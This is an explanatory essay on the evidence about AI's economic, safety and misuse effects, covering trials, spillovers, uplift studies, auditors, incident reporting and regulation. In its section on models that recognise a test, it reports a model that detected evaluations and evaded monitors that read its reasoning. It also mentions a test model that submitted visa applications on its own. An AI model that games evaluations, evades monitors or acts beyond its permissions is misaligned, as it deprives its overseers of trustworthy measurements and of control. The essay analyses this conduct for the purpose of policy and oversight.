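Predictions about AI's effect on the economy differ widely. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth over ten years.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, and checked whether pay and hours had changed more for chatbot users than for non-users.

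The average effects of chatbots on pay and hours were close to zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots daily or said they had become much more productive. Some users moved into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew about 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to raise the average.

Chatbots could still have made these workers more productive. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported average time savings of 3%. If workers received half of that as higher pay, their earnings would rise by 1.5%, which is too little for the newer analysis to rule out. Most chatbot users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks, so their employers may have kept most of the benefit. Company financial data might show this, but the researchers had it only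 up to 2022.

The study also covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. Companies have since released agents that can do a day's work alone, so the Danish result is a poor guide to AI's effect on pay in late 2026, just as METR's first trial is a poor guide to its effect on programmers' speed.

### Effects on people who do not use it

A comparison between users and non-users cannot detect a change that affects both equally. Suppose clients start asking chatbots simple legal questions, and every lawyer's pay falls by 5% as a result. A study like the Danish one would find no effect on pay, because pay would have fallen equally for lawyers who use chatbots and lawyers who don't.

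Researchers in the United States had found that employment of young workers was falling in occupations exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern in Denmark, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This counts against the idea that employers were replacing their own junior staff with chatbots. The result is equally consistent with a loss of work to customers or competitors who used AI and with a cause unrelated to AI.

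Spillovers can be harmful, as they were for people who caught smallpox from inoculated neighbours, or beneficial, as when a driverless car avoids hitting a pedestrian. They can also be larger than the direct effect. Alexander describes an experiment with free hospital insurance in Karnataka, India. After 18 months, 13.5% of people in the groups with free insurance were using it each year, compared with 7.7% in the control group. The direct effect of being offered insurance was not significant, and much of the increase came from spillovers, perhaps because neighbours showed one another how to make a claim.

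Researchers can measure spillovers by comparing whole communities instead of individuals. Wyse and Meyer in effect did this by counting deaths among all low-income adults in a state, including those not enrolled in Medicaid. Oregon's lottery, by contrast, insured only a small share of the state's uninsured people. Baicker and colleagues warned that insuring everyone might overcrowd clinics or lead to investment in new ones, and that their study could detect neither effect. AI companies usually release a chatbot to most of the world at once, which leaves few communities without it to use as a comparison.

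### Products that users wish did not exist

Economists often value a product by asking how much people would have to be paid to give it up. By this measure AI is very valuable, since the technical workers whom METR surveyed would have given up 29% of their salary to keep it for a month. But the question assumes that everyone else keeps the product. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and three other economists asked American college students about TikTok and Instagram. Students wanted to be paid to leave while others stayed, but on average they would have paid to have everyone leave, including themselves. Many used the apps partly because being the only one without them was worse.

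AI could create the same trap wherever people compete. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and each would pay $20 for an AI that polishes applications, because anyone without it would lose out. The usual method would value the AI at $2,000. But there are still only ten jobs, so the applicants as a group gain nothing and each spend $20. Employers might gain from clearer applications, or lose if they can no longer tell who writes well.

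Bursztyn's team studied social media, and much of what people do with AI involves no such contest. Someone who uses a chatbot to understand a medical letter is no worse off when others do the same. So how far AI's users are caught in a trap depends on how they use it. Researchers could find out by asking them the same two questions.

### Harms too rare to have happened yet

A trial in which nobody is severely harmed can easily give a false impression of safety. If each person has the same small chance p of being harmed, the chance that none of n people are harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n cases with no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

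Suppose 2,000 people talk to a new chatbot for a month and none has a psychotic episode. The true monthly rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,000. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in early 2025, and among that many people this rate would mean 750,000 people a month. The rule gives only an upper limit, and the real number might be zero. The limit is this high because the trial was small, so a critic could not cite it as evidence that the chatbot causes harm.

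The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about one. By the rule of three, the cars could still have been about three times as deadly as human drivers, so the lack of deaths was almost no evidence of safety. Waymo's own later count is much more informative because it covered more miles and included serious injuries as well as deaths.

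The rule also assumes that the harm never happens without the technology. If it does, researchers need a comparison group and far more people. Suppose 100 people in a million have a severe mental crisis each year without using a chatbot, and using one raises this to 110. Among 500 million users, that would be 5,000 extra cases a year. But by the formula used for the imaginary fever remedy, a trial would need about 16 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

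We have hardly any cases to count when estimating the risk of a catastrophe that would affect a whole society. ChatGPT appeared four years ago, and no AI system has caused a disaster on that scale. Even if the risk had been 50% a year, society would have had a one in 16 chance of getting through four years unharmed. Few people believe the risk was anywhere near that high, but they have to base that belief on what AI systems can do and how people control them. Four years without a catastrophe prove little about the risk, and even less about the risk from more capable systems that nobody has used yet.

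### Acting before the evidence is in

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on weak evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave them no time to prepare.

Adam Thierer argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. Anyone can imagine a disaster, and a rule to prevent it can deprive people of real benefits. The rule's victims are also hard to see, like the heart patients who died while American regulators waited for evidence on drugs such as timolol.

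In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied that demanding a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They noted that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They wanted the first rules to produce evidence, for example by making companies report incidents and by protecting employees who reveal risks. They did not call for governments to ban whatever might be dangerous.

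Thierer's approach works well when a harm shows up quickly and can be undone. The harm from OpenAI's flattering update met both conditions, and the company withdrew the update within days. The approach works badly when a harm stays hidden, as the deaths from heart-rhythm drugs did, or cannot be reversed. The proposal to begin with rules that produce evidence is stronger for those harms, because such rules are far less burdensome than a ban and governments can drop them if the danger proves imaginary. But a reporting rule cannot protect anyone from a catastrophe that happens without warning. Governments that take such a risk seriously would have to limit some systems based on laboratory tests and argument, and accept that they might be wrong.

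The doctors who planned the oxygen trial of 1953 faced a similar choice, and they limited the possible damage by giving the suspect treatment to only about one baby in twelve. AI companies can also limit the damage by first releasing a model to a small, randomly chosen share of users. If 1% of 500 million people used it for a month and none suffered a particular harm, the true rate would probably be below 3 in 5 million, or fewer than 300 people a month after a full release. This works only if the company would notice the harm. The test would also miss harm to people outside it, such as the victims of a user who got the model's help with a crime.

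## Which of medicine's institutions AI has

Releasing an AI model to a small group first protects everyone else only if somebody notices when the model does harm. In medicine, trial boards, regulators, registries and journals did that job. As of December 2026, AI has some version of most of these institutions, but few can make a company act. Most also look only for hazards, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, and do not assess whether a product does its users more good than harm.

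| Function | What AI has | Who runs or pays for it | Can it compel companies? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | Scattered uplift studies | Universities, nonprofits, governments | No | Benefit and hazard |
| Registration and publication | Voluntary | Each research team | No | Benefit and hazard |
| Pooled reviews | Occasional summaries | Governments and academics | No | Mostly hazard |
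| Proof before release | Company safety frameworks, some state and EU duties | Companies and regulators | Partly | Mostly hazard |
| Outside auditors | Promised by 31 December 2026 | The companies they audit | No | Hazard |
| Incident reporting | State and EU duties, a planned federal system | Governments | Partly | Hazard |
| Stopping rules | Companies' own rules | Companies | No | Hazard |
| Liability | Lawsuits, stricter EU rules from 9 December 2026 | Courts and the people who sue | Yes, after the harm | Harm |

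### Novices in a laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons. The best models beat experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, but a test score is only a surrogate endpoint for what someone can do in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured that practical skill directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

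In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the ordinary internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The judges did not know who had used AI.

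Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the confidence interval for the success rate with AI ran from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Detecting even a doubling of the 6.6% would take about 320 people in each group, by the formula used for the imaginary fever remedy.

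Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, though the difference just missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into virologists in eight weeks. It does not show that those models were useless to them, and it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

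Between the second week and the eighth, participants without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while those with AI came to think it had helped them less. One reason may be that the models often produced wrong genetic sequences. Participants with AI ordered their materials sooner, but were about as likely as the others to order the right ones.

### Why AI trials are hard to run

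*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 2025 interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and seven examined how AI might help an attacker.

A company can update a model halfway through a trial without telling anyone. One researcher planning a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun to refuse many more requests, apparently because of an update. Companies could prevent this by keeping one version available until a study ends, but researchers cannot make them do it.

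In a trial of AI, people in the control group can also use it through any web browser. Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 20% to 40%, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group will then succeed 25% of the time, and the trial will find a gain of 15 percentage points instead of 20. Hong and colleagues gave participants special laptops and blocked AI sites on the laboratory's network. Four of the 76 people in their control group still admitted to using AI occasionally for study, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

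Researchers cannot blind participants to whether they are using a chatbot, so some of the measured effect may come from what people expect AI to do.

The interviewees also warned against generalizing too far from the results. A misuse study can test only a few of the routes an attacker might take, so finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others. Governments often want to know how much a model will help people who have had years to learn to use it, which a short trial with beginners cannot measure.

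One interviewee suggested that companies choose at random who gets a new product first. This would add little cost, because companies often release products in stages anyway when they cannot serve everyone at once. Researchers could then compare the people who have the product with those still waiting. The results would apply to real users and could reveal benefits as well as harms.

### Rules for better trials

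Medical researchers have shared standards for trials, including a checklist that gained 14 extra items for AI in 2020. Researchers who test general-purpose AI had no such standard. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for them, based on practice in medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. The guidelines include using one fixed version of the model, writing down the analysis plan beforehand, and stating which people and tasks the result applies to. Another is to randomise whole teams or classes instead of individuals if participants are likely to share what they learn from AI.

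The guidelines also set a strict test for new claims of cause and effect, allowing a false alarm in 1 of 200 trials instead of the usual 1 in 20. METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down would have failed this test, because its confidence interval only just excluded zero. By the formula used for the fever remedy, the stricter test would require about 70% more participants, which would be hard for teams that already struggle to finish before the model changes.

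Nobody can enforce these guidelines. Medical journals could insist on registration, but AI researchers can post a paper online without a journal. Companies often report studies only in a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that system cards may not make clear whether participants had a day or a week to do a task.

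### Unpublished and uncombined results

Hong and colleagues registered their trial in advance and published a result that would disappoint anyone hoping for a dramatic effect, but they did both voluntarily. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, researchers had published nine, had four under review, and did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. Only one person from an AI company agreed to an interview, so the true share of unpublished studies is probably higher.

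Secrecy can make the public evidence overstate or understate what AI can do. An AI company could hide a trial showing that its tutor teaches nothing, as drug companies hid disappointing trials. But a team that found a chatbot very helpful to a would-be poisoner would have a good reason to keep the details private, and if such studies stay secret, the published ones will make AI look safer than it is. A confidential register could reduce both problems, because researchers would record every study before it began and officials could see the dangerous results without publishing them.

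AI also has no equivalent of Cochrane's regularly updated reviews. The *International AI Safety Report* summarises a large amount of research but does not keep a running estimate of how much AI helps or harms people in each use. Combining the studies would be difficult because researchers do not agree on what "uplift" means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND uses the word for any improvement in human performance from AI. The UK AI Security Institute uses it for help that AI might give to bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model to the next, which involves no human users.

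### Proof before release

No federal law in the United States requires a company to show that a general-purpose model is safe before releasing it. Companies instead write safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish these frameworks, along with system cards. California can fine a company that fails to publish or follow its framework, but the company decides how much risk the framework allows.

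The Trump administration has opposed AI rules that differ from state to state. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order as protecting companies from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the state duties remain unless Congress or the courts remove them.

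Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine them. The Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties cover risk management, testing, human oversight and the assumptions developers make about what their data measure (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). Companies were due to start meeting them in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this to as late as December 2027.

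Like the American drug law of 1938, these rules mostly concern safety and do not require the proof of benefit that the 1962 law added. A chatbot that left pupils worse at mathematics could probably comply with all of them. The EU's ban on AI that infers the emotions of workers or pupils from their faces or voices is a partial exception, because one reason for the ban is doubt about whether such systems work. The ban exempts medical and safety uses.

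Some companies want binding rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the government could also block training or releases. Amodei's plan would give officials far more power than they have now, but it too concentrates on hazards.

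### Auditors the companies hire

In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with President Trump, and in December they agreed on deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December each is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for the internal controls that should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

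Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no set date to finish. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. The company will also write those standards itself.

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace one who finds too many problems. Financial auditors have the same reason to be lenient, but laws govern their independence and investors can sue them. The sponsor of a drug trial usually pays the members of the trial's monitoring board too, but they have a defined job and see the results before the sponsor does. AI auditors could become useful if they had similar protection and could publish their findings.

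Evaluators who work inside an AI company may learn more than visiting auditors, because they could see failed tests and internal arguments that never reach a system card. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. So far, Anthropic grants this access voluntarily.

Governments also test some models before release. The newsletter Superintelligence reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements for such tests with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that Microsoft signed one with the UK AI Security Institute. Taxpayers fund both bodies, but both depend on the companies for access to the models, and neither can keep a model off the market.

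### Models that recognise a test

An auditor's tests are useful only if a model behaves the same way in them as in ordinary use. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. An AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone planning it, because its training may reward good behaviour in situations that look like tests.

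OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the model took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks.

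A model's score could improve because it behaves better or because it recognises more tests. Suppose a model does something improper in 5% of real tasks, but in only 0.5% of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, auditors will measure a rate of 1.4%. If the next version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate will fall to 0.7%. The company could sincerely report that it had halved the problem, although the rate in real tasks was still 5%.

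OpenAI's results do not show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. Researchers could find out more by building tests from real tasks or by checking a sample of what the model does for customers. The second method raises privacy problems, but it measures how the model behaves in actual use, which is what matters.

### The dispute over perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

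Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or piece of a word, gives a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the continuations that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. If the probability were one in four, the perplexity would be 4, so lower is better. Perplexity is an attractive measure because it is easy to calculate and changes smoothly as models improve. Companies could also compare models on the same text without first agreeing on which jobs AI should be able to do.

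Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at writing software or running an experiment without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more powerful.

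Kaplan's objection is a strong argument against using perplexity as the only limit. Hospitals made a similar mistake when they capped the oxygen concentration given to premature babies, because the danger to the babies' eyes depended on how long treatment lasted. Perplexity could still be useful as an early warning, since a sudden improvement would give companies reason to look harder at what a new model can do. But perplexity measures ability, and people can use the same ability to cure a disease or to spread one, so it cannot show whether a model's net effect is good.

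### Reporting incidents

In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue behavior" by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the order to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence official, will build a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

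The law already requires some incident reporting. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful models. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China.

AI incident-reporting systems suit events that a company can recognise at once, such as a model breaking into a computer. They would probably miss a chatbot that made its users slightly lonelier, because loneliness is common anyway. Doctors' reports missed the heart attacks that Vioxx caused for the same reason. Incident counts also need to be compared with how much a system is used, as car crashes are compared with miles driven. A company that reports more incidents may have more customers or better monitoring.

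### When to stop

The monitoring board of a drug trial decides in advance how bad the results must be for it to recommend stopping. AI companies have nothing quite like this for products already in use. The nearest proposal is Amodei's speed limit, which VandeHei and Allen describe as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version.

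A waiting period gives people time to find a problem, but it is a stopping rule only if they have agreed on what finding would make them stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he does not specify what evidence would change its mind. Semmelweis's opponents and the cardiologists who trusted heart-rhythm drugs would also have said they were open to evidence. The companies could make their promises easier to check by naming in advance a result, such as a rate of improper actions, that would lead them to withdraw a model.

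AI companies have one advantage over drug makers in that they can withdraw a product faster. OpenAI replaced its flattering model for every user within about a day, whereas a recalled drug may sit in bathroom cabinets for years. But companies cannot withdraw models that people have downloaded to run themselves.

### Paying for harm

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, prefers lawsuits to government approval. He says that fears about AI are "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that product liability should discipline AI companies. The European Union has strengthened liability with rules that start on 9 December 2026. People harmed by defective software will not have to prove that its maker was careless, but they must still show that a defect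 caused the harm.

One advantage of liability is that it can cover any kind of product. It also gives a company that expects to pay for harm a reason to look for it before anyone else does, and it does not require officials to predict every danger or approve every model.

But lawsuits work only when victims know what hurt them. The families of people killed by heart-rhythm drugs had good reason to blame the heart attack, and a pupil who learned less algebra because of a chatbot is unlikely to sue. Fear of lawsuits can also cause harm, as when it discouraged doctors from giving premature babies enough oxygen. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so the threat of liability would not be enough to prevent one.

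### A drug-style regulator

Harvard Business Review (2021) published an early argument for an agency like the FDA to check algorithms that decide who gets a loan, a job or a prison sentence. One reason was that such algorithms can make their predictions come true. If many employers use software that wrongly labels someone a bad worker, they won't hire that person and so won't discover the mistake. In Michigan, an algorithm falsely accused 34,000 unemployed people of fraud.

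The article proposed a trial in which the algorithm scores all job applicants but makes the hiring decisions for only a randomly chosen group, while people decide about the rest. If people hired applicants the algorithm had scored badly and those applicants did well, the algorithm would be making serious mistakes. Mukundan and colleagues give another reason for such a test. Software might accurately predict how long people stay in a job but not measure their diligence or improve anything when employers use it to choose staff. A trial could compare the results of hiring with and without it.

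This is a good case for requiring trials of AI that does one important job with a clear outcome, but a much weaker one for requiring them of a general-purpose model. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, but people use the same chatbot to write software, treat their anxiety and draft a will. A model could easily be beneficial in one use and harmful in another. Trials also take time. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time companies had released newer models. A regulator that required a finished trial of every version would delay improvements for months, and the harm would be hidden, as it is when a regulator delays approving a good drug.

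Many tests for hazards need no human participants and so can be faster, which makes a safety check before release more practical than proof of benefit. Quartz (2026) reports that Amodei compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, which all face binding safety rules, and that Anthropic wanted penalties tied to a company's global revenue. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) also proposed requiring developers to use outside evaluators and disclose incidents.

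According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Some supporters of regulation share this worry. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argues that AI needs rules but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research organisation, found that an OpenAI proposal described how federal law would override state laws in far more detail than how anyone would measure risk. It concluded that most of what the system would need to work did not yet exist.

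That is a good reason for someone other than the companies to write the rules, but it does not show that the rules would be bad. Drug makers fought the demand for proof in court, and it would be odd to conclude that the same demand becomes harmful when a company supports it. The more important test is whether the rules can produce findings that hurt the companies that asked for them. Amodei's plan, as written, passes because the government could block Anthropic's own training. A law that let each company choose its auditor and keep the report private would fail.

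A regulator could also pay for trials that companies have no reason to run. That would help fill the gap in evidence about benefits without delaying any release. For example, it could fund a yearly trial of the most popular AI tutors that measures how well pupils do in exams they sit without the tutors.

Any new federal law on AI is unlikely to pass. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation in the US has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes for light rules that preserve innovation, and notes that a bill would have to survive a veto from a president who also prefers light rules.
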